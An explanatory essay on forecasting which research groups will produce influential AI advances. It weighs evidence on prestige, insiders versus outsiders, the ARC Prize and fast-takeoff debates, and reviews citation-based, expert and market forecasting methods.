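Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, offer an explanation for the workplace effect. They studied 78,802 faculty members in 25 disciplines and counted the funded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in each department. In fields where professors usually publish with their own research groups, the most prestigious tenth of departments had 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Three to four years after moving, professors who joined a department with more funded researchers had about 0.9 more group members than similar professors who joined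 one with fewer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this extra labour largely explains why elite professors publish more, but their figures suggest a smaller role. With each step up through ten levels of prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with members of their groups and 0.04 more without them, so papers written with group members account for about 60% of the increase. In computer science, the top departments, which together employ about a tenth of professors, had 13% of the funded researchers, compared with 32% in biology. Computer science had the smallest share of any field where professors usually publish with their groups.

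More recent evidence also suggests that the institution matters, at least for highly cited work. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that foreign-trained faculty in the United States produce more papers in the top 1% by citations than other faculty do. The difference almost disappears among faculty of the same field and rank at the same institution. A good workplace could explain this, but so could hiring, if each institution recruits equally strong people from both groups.

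If these findings carry over to AI companies, part of a famous lab's advantage comes from its staff and chips. A forecast that already includes those resources should give the lab's name less weight, or it will count the same advantage twice.

### How prestige helps ideas spread

Prestige can also affect how ideas spread after a paper is published. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examines how ideas move between computer science departments when one hires a researcher trained at another. Prestigious departments train a large share of the professors other departments hire, so ideas that start there have more ways to spread.

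Morgan and colleagues simulated this process and found that ideas from prestigious departments spread faster and further than ideas of similar quality from elsewhere. An idea from a less prestigious department had to be better to spread as far. The simulation shows that hiring alone could produce unequal attention, even if every reader judged ideas fairly. It doesn't measure how much of the inequality in AI comes from hiring. Ideas in AI can also spread through preprints and shared code.

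A lab's fame affects adoption counts less than citation counts, because developers usually test a method before adopting it. But they can only test methods they have heard of, so a famous lab's ideas may still have an advantage.

### When reputation is useful for prediction

A lab's reputation can help predict which papers will become influential even if it does nothing to improve the research. It may reflect things that outsiders can't measure directly, such as the skill of the lab's researchers or the quality of its unpublished work. Suppose that 10% of papers from a famous lab become influential, compared with 2% from other groups, and that reviewers who don't know the authors praise papers that will become influential three times as often as other papers. A praised paper then has a 25% chance of becoming influential if it came from the famous lab and about a 6% chance if it came from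 another group.

If the reviewers knew who wrote the papers, their praise is weaker evidence for the famous lab's paper, because some of it may be due to the lab's name. Multiplying by three again would count the lab's reputation twice.

The weight to give reputation also depends on the outcome being predicted. Reputation should help most with citations or funding, since fame affects both directly, and less with which method will save the most compute, because an experiment gives the same result whoever invented the method. It is also a poor guide to policy, because if a lab's fame comes from its researchers, paying another lab to advertise itself will not produce more breakthroughs.

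The simplest check is to forecast past years with and without reputation as an input, using only what people knew at the time, and compare the forecasts' accuracy. If reputation doesn't improve a forecast that already includes staff, compute and earlier results, the forecaster can leave it out.

### Discounting citations for fame

A forecaster who wants to compare groups by research quality rather than attention can subtract the citations that a famous group's name probably added. Suppose a famous group, A, and a lesser-known group, B, each published 20 papers in the same year and subfield. Five years later, A's papers average 150 citations and B's average 80, so A appears to be 88% ahead.

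The forecaster then needs an estimate of what A's fame is worth. One way is to find other papers from that year that received similar scores from reviewers who couldn't see the authors. Suppose that, among these papers, those by authors as famous as A's received 1.6 times as many citations as those by authors like B's. Dividing A's average by 1.6 gives

150 / 1.6 ≈ 94,

which reduces A's lead over B to 17%.

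This discount is probably too large. Reviewers' scores are rough, so famous groups' papers may be better in ways the scores miss. Some of the 1.6 would then reflect quality. If fame and unmeasured quality contribute equally, each accounts for a factor of about 1.26, because 1.26 × 1.26 is close to 1.6. A's adjusted average would then be 119, and its lead 48%. The forecaster should report the range from 17% to 48%, since the data can't show which figure is right.

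The same adjustment applies to counts of highly cited papers. If a paper from B counts as highly cited at 200 citations, a paper from A should need between 252 and 320. Suppose six of A's papers reach 200 citations, four reach 252 and three reach 320, while two of B's reach 200. The adjustment then reduces A's count from three times B's to between 1.5 and 2 times B's.

The forecaster should use a measure of fame from before the papers came out, and a citation window of at least five years because novel work can be recognised late. Citing habits can also favour some groups for reasons other than fame. For example, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another. Comparing papers with the same type of funding would remove some of that effect, but it could hide a real difference in quality between company and university research.

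## Comparing insiders, newcomers and outsiders

A researcher at a famous lab has more than the lab's name. They also have expert colleagues and often know about results that the lab hasn't published. People call such a researcher an insider, but the word can refer to three different advantages:

- Training: the person has learned the field's methods, usually through a degree or several years of practice.
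- Contacts: the person knows leading researchers well enough to hear about ideas early and to recruit good colleagues.
- Access: the person works, or recently worked, at an organisation that uses unpublished methods.

A graduate student at a little-known university may have training but no connections or access to any company's methods, and even a well-connected professor may lack that access. A former employee's knowledge of a lab's methods may go out of date as the lab replaces them. A newcomer, meaning an organisation with no earlier record at the frontier, may have training, connections and access through its staff.

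### Distant experts in open contests

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving problems that their own laboratories could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems. They asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They compared winners with losers, allowing for the hours each person had worked and for who had chosen to enter.

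Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step away from a person's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. At that rate, going from one end of the scale to the other would raise a 12% chance of winning, the average among the people surveyed, to about 14%. But their type of model normally gives changes in probability, so they may have meant 3.3 percentage points per step, or about 20 points across the scale. The survey included only 39 winners, and the result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

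About 65% of the outsiders surveyed had doctorates. People with fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win than generalists. Most winners had adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. One winner, a protein crystallographer, used a standard method from her field to solve a toxicology problem that a company's specialists had failed to solve.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also looked at people outside the scientific establishment, a position that has more to do with contacts than with training. They used being a woman as a rough indicator because earlier research had found that women were often excluded from the inner circles of science. About 8% of the women who submitted solutions won, compared with 6% of the men. But women who read a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so those who did may have been unusually strong or confident.

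Contest results also leave out most of what insiders achieve. If a company's own scientists solve 90 of its 100 problems and outsiders solve three of the remaining ten, a study of the contest will include only the outsiders' three. Only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won a prize, and companies judged that only 49 of the 166 problems had been solved.

### When a leading scientist dies

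Outsiders may also be rare in a field because they choose not to enter it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

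After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations increased the most, by about 38%, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase.

Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Few of them were beginners. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer research and on ideas from outside it.

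The dead scientists had rarely controlled who could enter their fields. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The effect was stronger for more highly cited scientists, which fits this explanation. Close collaborators also seemed able to keep outsiders away after the death, especially if they influenced funding or publication.

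The 38% increase means that outsiders wrote more top papers than they would have if the leading scientist had lived, not that their papers were 38% better than insiders' papers. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams or very expensive projects. AI has both, since two people can invent a training method but only a rich company can train the largest models.

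### AI cases by training, contacts and access

Training, contacts and access can be separated in AI's own history too:

| Case | Training | Contacts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | In neural networks, not computer vision | Mainly in neural networks | Their own lab was a leader in neural networks |
| Early OpenAI, 2015–2016 | Yes | Yes | Recent, through former Google staff |
| Rotary position embeddings, 2021 | Yes | Few | None known |
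| FlashAttention, 2022 | Yes | Yes | None known |
| DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | Yes | Few outside China | None known |
| Muon, 2024 | Yes | Some | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, 2024–2025 | Yes | Yes | Recent, through former lab staff |

The Toronto group that built AlexNet resembles the successful InnoCentive entrants. Most computer-vision researchers in 2012 still designed by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. The group's members were outsiders only in computer vision, and they brought a method from neighbouring research on neural networks, in which one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had been a leading figure for decades.

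OpenAI was a newcomer in 2015, but co-founder Ilya Sutskever came from Google and the founders announced $1 billion in funding pledges. Its early success therefore supports the case for well-funded insiders rather than outsiders.

Rotary position embeddings are a better example of an outsider's success. Jianlin Su and his colleagues developed them at Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, and Su wrote about the idea on his Chinese-language blog. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, then explained it in English and used it in its models. Google and Meta later adopted it. Su's team invented the method despite his limited contacts, but it might have spread more slowly without other people's help.

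FlashAttention came from researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo. They reorganised a standard calculation so that a graphics chip spent less time moving data in and out of memory. This required detailed knowledge of how chips work, but Nvidia publishes much of that information, so the researchers did not need access to a leading AI lab.

Muon, an optimiser that can replace AdamW for much of a network, began even further from the large labs. Keller Jordan developed it while competing in a public challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible, building on ideas from researchers at MIT. He described it in a blog post instead of a conference paper. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, later used a modified version to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. By then, Jordan had joined OpenAI and Su was working at Moonshot, where he helped adapt Muon to larger models.

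DeepSeek is harder to classify. It belongs to a Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of advanced chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hired many recent graduates of leading Chinese universities. He said nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. The company was therefore an outsider to the American labs' networks, but it had strong researchers and far more money than most newcomers.

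All of these groups had training in a relevant field, but several had few contacts and no known access to a leading lab's secrets. This suggests that training is nearly essential for a breakthrough in AI methods and that access is not. However, most of these groups could read detailed papers from the leading labs. Now that labs publish less, an outsider may spend months rediscovering what frontier lab employees already know. The list also leaves out methods that remain secret, which probably makes access look less useful than it is.

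The table can't show how often each kind of group succeeds, because it includes hardly any failures. Su's employer was one of many small companies working on language models, and most of them produced nothing that other developers adopted. To estimate a success rate, a forecaster needs to count every comparable group that tried.

### The ARC Prize, a contest with a known number of entrants

The ARC Prize is one of the few places in AI where such a count exists. The researcher François Chollet designed its puzzles, each of which shows a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Contestants run their programs offline with limited computing power, so a rich lab can't win simply by using more chips.

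According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an earlier contest with the same kind of puzzle attracted 913 teams in 2020, and the first ARC Prize attracted 1,430 in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered in 2025. No team won the grand prize, which required a score of 85%, in 2024 or 2025. The best 2025 entry, whose authors worked at Nvidia, scored 24% on a harder set of puzzles than the 2024 set.

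Small teams still produced interesting methods. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 prize for best paper as sole author. Her Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answer in repeated steps, scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on the harder ones with only seven million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's. She worked at Samsung, so this was a small project inside a large company. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu won third prize with a network about a hundredth of that size, which learned each puzzle separately on one consumer graphics card. Gu was hardly an outsider, as he had already co-invented the Mamba network design.

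Results were much better in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the harder puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the first grand prize. If about as many teams entered as in 2025, these four were roughly 0.3% of entrants.

Small teams' systems have also come close to much larger ones on these tests. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the contest, reports that its 2024 entrants kept pace with a separate leaderboard that allowed frontier models and 1,000 times as much computing power. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a program must explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6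 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from different hidden tasks and test conditions, so they do not prove that Tufa's system was better. Faisal notes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special test set-up.

A small team probably has a better chance in this contest than elsewhere. The limit on computing power removes a rich lab's main advantage, and programs that do well on the contest's puzzles may be useless for other work. But all the 2026 winners published their code, so other developers can test whether the methods are useful elsewhere.

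### Start-ups founded by former lab staff

Start-ups founded by former lab staff since 2024 combine all three kinds of insider advantage with a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion within a year of its founding in 2024. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first funding round, and Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in a later round. In 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for a company seeking alternatives to current language models.

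Their output is hard to judge. Thinking Machines Lab has released a product for adapting existing models and published several technical articles. Safe Superintelligence has published very little, which could mean it has no important results or is keeping them secret. A forecaster should not count the missing papers as failures yet, or treat the founders' reputations as results.

Four earlier start-ups give a rough idea of the odds. Former staff of leading labs founded Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept and Inflection in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic became a frontier lab, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft hired away the leaders of the other three in 2024. One success in four is high for start-ups, but the true rate is probably lower because these are famous examples, not a complete list. It is still likely to be much higher than the rate for newcomers without such founders.

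### Could a small team make a decisive advance alone?

The cases so far concern methods that other people built into their systems. A small team might also discover something so powerful that the team overtakes every large lab before any of them can copy the discovery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about this possibility in 2008.

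Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than faster hardware, and estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. If so, a small group with the right idea would not need a data centre. He also thought AI systems would be too different from one another to share improvements easily, so the group would keep its lead.

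Hanson expected progress to be spread across many organisations. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standard designs, which makes it easier to share improvements. He also thought advanced AI would depend on large amounts of knowledge and computing power, not on a few brilliant insights.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with later events and concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. In Hanson's favour, most developers now use the Transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, images and speech. AlexNet and its successors also depended on rapid growth in computing power. But Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before computer simulations of whole human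 brains, while Hanson thought the simulations were slightly more likely to come first.

This comparison tests the assumptions behind the two forecasts but not the main forecast, because no AI had yet improved itself in the way Yudkowsky described. It also covers a period when labs shared most of their ideas. If labs now keep their best methods secret, Hanson's case is weaker, although secrecy would make a large lab more likely to pull ahead than a small team.

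In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general argument against a sudden advance by a small team. He argued that a technology that will eventually be very valuable is usually worth something in an early, crude form. That attracts money and competitors, who find the easy improvements first. By the time the technology is powerful enough to transform the economy, so many people are working on it that a small group is unlikely to find a huge improvement everyone else has missed.

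Christiano accepted that large jumps happen in neglected areas. He guessed that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, but very few people had worked seriously on Go programs before. The Wright brothers also had little competition, but their first aeroplane needed years of improvement before it had much economic value. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him because the first bomb was a sudden jump in destructive power, but the United States, not a small outsider, built it with an enormous budget.

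Yudkowsky replied that an almost complete invention can be nearly worthless, since having 95% of the technology needed to build a self-reproducing organism doesn't give someone 95% of an organism. If general intelligence works the same way, companies may see little reason to invest in the right approach until it suddenly succeeds. He also pointed out that even financial markets, where thousands of people have a strong incentive to look ahead, often react late to important news.

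### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered approach

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like the brain, gave a version of this reply in 2025. He argued that language models will never reach superintelligence and that researchers will eventually find a much more efficient approach. The human brain shows that such an approach is possible, because people have learned to do science, build rockets and run companies with brains of the same basic design.

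Byrnes guessed that the new approach could learn to human level on roughly one consumer graphics card. He expected that getting from the first version that looked relevant to general intelligence to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and at most two years. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build it once the method became known.

He argues that companies would not invest early because a system that learned more as a brain does would earn little money for a long time. Language models became useful quickly because they learned to imitate human writing. A more brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding from the beginning, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and it would long remain worse than existing language models. The crowd that Christiano expects would therefore arrive only after the hardest work was done.

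Byrnes conceded that people rarely make a sudden breakthrough in a highly profitable technology that they could have made years earlier. His exceptions included wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that people can miss a good idea, but wheeled suitcases are weak evidence about AI, where companies spend billions of dollars on research.

His critics made several other objections:

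- Several newer network designs perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better, which suggests that progress depends mainly on scale. Another reader answered that they may all share the same limitation because they belong to the same general approach.
- The brain has around 100 trillion connections. If each one needs a byte of storage, a model of the same size would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a consumer graphics card. The objection assumes that a computer would need as many connections as the brain.
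- Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding a simple principle behind its intelligence, so there is little reason to expect one in the next five or ten years.
- If language models stop improving, the large labs can move their researchers and chips to other approaches and search for the new method themselves.

One sceptic also gave a reason to take Byrnes's view seriously. Performing about as many calculations as a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Small groups are only now becoming able to afford many experiments at that scale, so past failures are weaker evidence about the next decade than they would otherwise be. The sceptic still thought that falling computing costs and the growth of AI research could not by themselves justify more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within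 ten years.

### What would favour each side

If a small group matched the leading models across many kinds of work with less than a hundredth of their training compute, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes and Yudkowsky. A high score on one type of puzzle would not be enough. The evidence would be stronger if the method had earned almost no money a year earlier, or if large labs could not reproduce it within a year of learning how it worked.

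Christiano and Hanson would look right if new approaches attracted customers and investors while they were still weak, and if large developers continued to absorb outside ideas within months. Rotary position embeddings and Muon fit this pattern. Small groups invented both methods but gained no lasting lead, because anyone could use the published ideas.

The absence of a surprising small-team success is only weak evidence against Byrnes, since he expects few visible signs until shortly before the breakthrough. His predictions about language models are easier to test. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines and software libraries, rather than become independent researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, to show that a problem can remain unsolved for a long time even if the answer turns out to be simple. AI helped to prove the hypothesis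 in November 2026.

That proof makes language models look much more useful for difficult research than Byrnes expected, though it does not rule out a cheaper approach to intelligence. If such an approach exists, a leading lab's own models now seem more likely to find it than a small team working without them. A small team that rents those models would also have a better chance than before, although the labs can use their newest versions first.

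## Methods for identifying influential groups in advance

Most forecasting methods predict which topics will grow or which papers will attract citations, and few predict which organisation will succeed.

Clauset (2021) said in a talk on predicting discoveries that "predictability depends on context", and a method that works for topics or people can fail for organisations. In 2011, a forecaster might have predicted that neural networks would spread, that Geoffrey Hinton would write another influential paper, or that the University of Toronto would lead the field for years. The first two predictions would have been right. The third would have looked right in 2012, when researchers at Toronto created AlexNet, but much less so after they moved to Google.

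### Extrapolating from a researcher's record

The simplest forecast is that people who have done well will keep doing well. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tested this on 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. They measured each paper by its citations after ten years, and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The papers just before it were cited no more than the physicist's usual work, so there was no run of improving papers from which to predict it.

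The typical level of a person's work was much more stable. Sinatra and colleagues describe it with the formula

citations = Q × p,

where Q is a fixed number for each researcher and p is a random number that represents the potential of the project, or luck. To estimate Q from a long record, one takes the geometric mean of the citations to the researcher's papers and divides it by about 2.5, the typical value of p. If the geometric mean is 20 citations, Q is about 8. One hit has little effect, because multiplying the citations of one paper in a list of 20 by ten raises Q by only 12%. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95% had the same Q in the early and late halves of their record, within the range expected from chance.

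Q is a good guide to a long record but a poor guide to the next paper. Under the model, a physicist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 250 citations, compared with 30 for a physicist with a Q of 1.2. Going by the variances that Sinatra and colleagues report, however, differences in Q explain only about 18% of the variation in individual papers' citations on a logarithmic scale, and luck explains the rest. A paper by someone whose Q is one standard deviation above average would get more citations than an average physicist's paper only about 63% of the time.

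Sinatra and colleagues also used researchers' first 20 papers to predict their h-indexes after 40 papers. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of researchers, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model's margins of error are right. The figure rose to 81% when they used 50 papers to predict the h-index after 70. Neither test is very demanding, because at least half of the papers that count towards the final h-index were already known. Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013) describes a similar problem with an earlier model. An h-index can never fall, so a model can always predict next year's value fairly well from today's, even if it can't predict anything about future papers.

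The ten-year citation window makes the method slow for AI. A forecaster in 2026 could calculate Q only from papers published by 2016, before the Transformer. A shorter window would let forecasters include newer papers, but would give a less reliable estimate. The physicists studied had also all lasted 20 years in research, so the sample leaves out most of those who did badly early on.

Researchers also disagree about what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues call it an ability but could not find its cause, and they accept that education or employer might contribute. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved version of an older model, in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of their references, can explain the same findings without invoking talent. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) suggests that a person's work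 can be unusually successful for part of their career. If so, their recent papers deserve more weight than their older ones.

A forecaster could predict a lab's output by adding up its researchers' records. But nobody knows how much of their Q researchers keep when they change employers, so the prediction would be least reliable for a new company that has just hired famous people.

### Early warnings from citation networks

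Another approach is to wait until a paper appears and then measure how other researchers respond to it. James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT built a system called DELPHI to do this. It works in three steps, which MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* describes:

1. Build a network that links papers, authors and institutions.
2. Calculate features of each paper's place in the network, and how they change over time.
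3. Train a model to predict which papers will rank in the top 5% for influence five years after publication.

Weis and Jacobson used 29 features of papers from 42 biotechnology journals, including changes in the authors' h-indexes and the number of different researchers citing the paper. Their measure of influence resembles the one search engines use to rank web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more.

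Chemistry World reports that DELPHI identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnology papers in a blinded test. It missed the paper that introduced a method for studying how chromosomes fold, partly because many citations to it came from journals outside the database. For the same reason, DELPHI could easily miss an AI paper that other fields adopt.

The test covered only successes, so it can't show how often DELPHI raises false alarms. A system that flagged every paper would have found all 20. In a better comparison, reported by MIT News, DELPHI found more than twice as many of the most influential papers as citation counts alone. It also found 60% of the influential papers that a citation threshold would have missed.

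Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5% by 2023. They made these forecasts before the outcome was known, but nobody seems to have published a score for them.

The system's main weakness for finding unknown groups is that it needs citations. In their reply to critics on MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science*, Weis and Jacobson explain that only reputational features, such as the author and the journal, exist before a paper is cited. Once it has several citations, their pattern matters most. The system therefore mostly measures reputation on the day a paper appears, and it becomes more useful only after other researchers have cited it.

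Critics said it would reinforce existing biases. Daniel Koch, a biophysicist, objected that a model trained on citations just rewards "scientific self-reference". Ludo Waltman, who studies research evaluation at Leiden University, told *Nature* (*Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact*, 2021) that such a tool could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If funders follow it, more researchers will enter the chosen areas and cite one another, and the predictions will come true whether or not the areas deserved the money. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* quotes Anders Sandberg's related point that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

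Waltman's objection is a strong argument against using the system to award grants. It matters less to a safety researcher or government office that only wants to know which papers to read, since private reading doesn't bring money into a field. But any bias in the citations would still affect their choice of papers.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Some researchers forecast topics instead of papers. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022 preprint; journal article 2023) extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992–2020. It linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both, then used ten computer methods to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within one, three or five years.

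They scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random pair that later becomes linked above a random pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best methods reached about 93% for pairs that at least one later paper combined, and over 99.5% for pairs that at least three combined.

Most of a method's top predictions can be wrong even when its AUC is high, because so few pairs ever become linked. Suppose 1% of ten million pairs become linked. A method with an AUC of 93% might find 80,000 of these 100,000 pairs while wrongly flagging a tenth of the others, or 990,000 pairs. About 7% of the flagged pairs would then be correct. That is about seven times better than chance, but an expert would have more than a million pairs to read.

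The best methods used hand-designed features, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, and outperformed methods that learned everything from the network. A very simple method also did well. It adds up the links each concept already has, so it predicts that popular concepts will combine with others. Much of the predictability therefore probably comes from the continued growth of popular subjects, which a forecaster could have guessed.

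Krenn and colleagues state that their forecasts do not predict whether a new combination will matter. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) addressed this by adding citation data from more than 21 million papers across science and predicting the impact of combinations that nobody had yet published. They report an AUC above 90% in most experiments. They, too, measure impact by citations, so their forecasts share the weaknesses of citation counts.

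The methods in both studies can only combine existing concepts. A forecast made in 2016 could have linked "attention" with "translation", but it could not have included the Transformer, which did not yet exist. Identifying a promising pair of concepts also does not show which group will combine them.

### Forecasts of fast-growing research areas

CSET's forecasts are more practical because they cover whole research areas and list the institutions working in them. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) set out the original method in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. They used citations to divide tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 small research areas. An area had exceptional growth if its share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its earlier peak to three years after the forecast.

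They ranked the areas with the formula

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × recency + 0.100 × reference change + 0.113 × top-journal papers.

Stage is higher for areas that peaked recently or are still growing, and recency is higher when more of the papers are new. Reference change measures whether authors have begun to cite newer work. The last term counts papers in 250 leading journals. All four terms are on a standard scale, so their weights are comparable. The two most important terms simply describe recent growth.

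Klavans and colleagues borrowed their measure of accuracy from weather forecasting. It is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. Their target was 25%, which a forecaster can reach by getting one warning in three right and catching half of all events.

The 2014 forecasts did better than that for computing. About 43% of the computing areas they flagged grew exceptionally, compared with 5% of all the computing areas considered. They flagged 65% of the computing areas that grew exceptionally. Eight of their ten highest-ranked computing areas grew as predicted, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

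These results are too favourable for two reasons. Klavans and colleagues chose the weights using outcomes from the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, so the 2014 test was not fully independent. They also set the number of warnings at one and a half times the number of areas that later grew, a figure a real forecaster could not have known.

The method did much worse in practice. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from ETO, the CSET project that publishes the forecasts, reports that only about 10% of the areas flagged by ETO's first public model grew as predicted. Fewer than 9% of areas in the replacement model's data were in the fast-growing group, so the first model may have been little better than choosing at random.

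The replacement is a neural network with 141 features. ETO reports much better results, but it tested the network on research areas that were left out of the training data but came from the same years. The network could therefore have learned what happened in those years, such as a boom in language models, and applied it to the test areas. This is a form of data leakage, in which a test includes information that a forecaster would not have had. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found leakage problems affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. ETO's current forecasts cover 2026–2028, so they can't be properly scored until at least 2029.

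Even a correct forecast about an area can point to the wrong organisation. In 2018, Klavans and colleagues ranked generative adversarial networks as the top area for AI applications. They named Google's parent company, Alphabet, as its leading institution because it had published the most papers, but the method came from the University of Montreal. A forecaster could have used the list to find companies that would develop the idea, but not to identify its inventors.

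### Chip purchases, hiring and staff moves

Publications appear after the research is done. Spending and hiring can come earlier, so they may give more warning, especially now that labs publish less. A forecaster can estimate each lab's computing power every quarter, count its research job advertisements, record who joins and leaves, and check whether advances follow one to three years after these figures change.

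Nobody seems to have published a record of how accurate this method's predictions have been, and the data on chip ownership, job advertisements and staff moves all have the gaps described earlier.

The indicators also predict different things. The earlier comparisons of labs suggest that growth in computing power predicts who will train a leading model better than it predicts who will invent a new method.

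Staff moves may be better evidence about individual researchers. An employer that recruits a little-known researcher has often interviewed them and may have seen their unpublished work, so the offer reflects information that outsiders lack. But Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after he published Muon, so his move could help predict his next advance but could not have helped predict Muon. Recruitment would be most useful for prediction if it often happened before a researcher's first success, but no public dataset can yet show whether it does.

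### Asking experts

Experts can use information that no database contains. A Delphi study is a common way to collect their views. The experts answer questions separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, which reduces the influence of the most confident or senior participants.

The Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts how to improve AI forecasting. They invited 32 people, of whom 15 took part and 12 rated the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5. The most important question, with an average of 4.62, was how to check whether forecasts are any good. The ratings of methods included some surprises:

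| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics with judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Observing AI labs from inside | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

Only six to eight people rated each method's importance, so small differences in score mean little. The low score for tournaments is odd, because tournaments are one of the few methods that automatically produce the track record the same experts wanted most.

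The study made no forecasts, so it has no track record to assess, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues give one striking example of a successful extrapolation. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Their extrapolation gave the date but couldn't identify IBM as the organisation that would build the winning program.

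Experts could estimate the probability that each of ten named groups will publish a widely adopted method by a fixed date. The panel should include people from several labs, because employees know more about their own lab than outsiders do but may be too optimistic about it or unable to reveal what they know. There is no large public record of scored expert forecasts about which organisation will make an AI breakthrough.

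### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets produce forecasts about organisations. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 79 cents implies a probability of about 79%. Advocates expect prices to become more accurate as more people trade. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) notes that earlier trials inside companies and intelligence agencies were small, but public markets now handle billions of dollars a month.

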